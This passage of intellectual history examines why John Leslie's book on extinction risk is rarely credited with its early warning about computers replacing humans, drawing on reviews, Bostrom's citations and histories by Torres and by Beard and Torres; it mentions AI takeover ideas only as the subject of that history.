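Routledge did not use the danger from computers to promote Leslie's book either. The back cover lists nuclear war, holes in the ozone layer, disease, genetic engineering, asteroids and supernovas. The publisher's longer description mentions catastrophes ranging from deadly diseases to high-energy physics experiments.

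This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can mention 23 dangers in a short review. Suppose that four writers each choose six of them at random. The chance that all four leave out computers is

$$\left(\frac{17}{23}\right)^4\approx 0.30,$$

so it would happen nearly a third of the time by luck alone. Reviewers do not choose at random, of course. They pick what they think will interest their readers, and both Allemang and Reilly picked the vacuum disaster, which is no more familiar than machine replacement and comes from the same chapter. It had the advantage of being new to most people, whereas they had met murderous robots in films.

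Bostrom's use of Leslie's book is better evidence than any of the reviews, because he knew the book well and was interested in machines. He cited it on plutonium, mass extinctions, the doomsday argument and the ethics of extinction. His entry on superintelligence cited eight works, none by Leslie. By 2001 a writer on that subject could find much more detail elsewhere.

### Leslie's place in later histories

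Later writers remember Leslie as a founder of the field, but seldom for his writing on computers. Bostrom (2009) counted three serious books and one major paper on existential risk in recent years. He began with Leslie's book and mentioned its 30 per cent estimate and the doomsday argument. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, traced the field back to Leslie's book and said that transhumanists had made it a more formal discipline in the early 2000s.

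In their later history, Beard and Torres named Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees as the most notable contributors to the field's foundation, but moved its beginning as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 article. They said that Bostrom considered existential risk as a whole, whereas earlier authors had tended to study particular threats, and that he widened the concern from extinction and the collapse of civilisation to anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential.

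The first reason also applies to Leslie, who had compared a longer list of dangers five years earlier and estimated their combined risk. The second reason is stronger because Leslie wrote about extinction and had no general term for a disaster that people survive but never recover from. Bostrom's definition gave later researchers a common subject, and Beard and Torres call it perhaps the most canonical definition to date.

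To explain how AI entered the field, Beard and Torres quote Joy's warning and Bostrom's passage about a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, which they say echoes Yudkowsky's ideas. They do not use Leslie as an example, although he had listed the replacement of humans by computers as a risk several years before Joy or Bostrom wrote.

Their account of the field's first period helps explain the omission. They attribute that period to transhumanists, who came to see that the technologies they hoped for could also destroy humanity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit that description, but Leslie came to the subject through cosmology.

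Ideas about the danger had also changed. Torres distinguished tools, which people use for a purpose, from agents, which can choose their own actions, and argued that an AI system becomes an agent once it reaches human-level intelligence. By that test, only the last nine words of Leslie's passage on computers are about agents, while Bostrom describes the machine as an agent from the first sentence of his entry.
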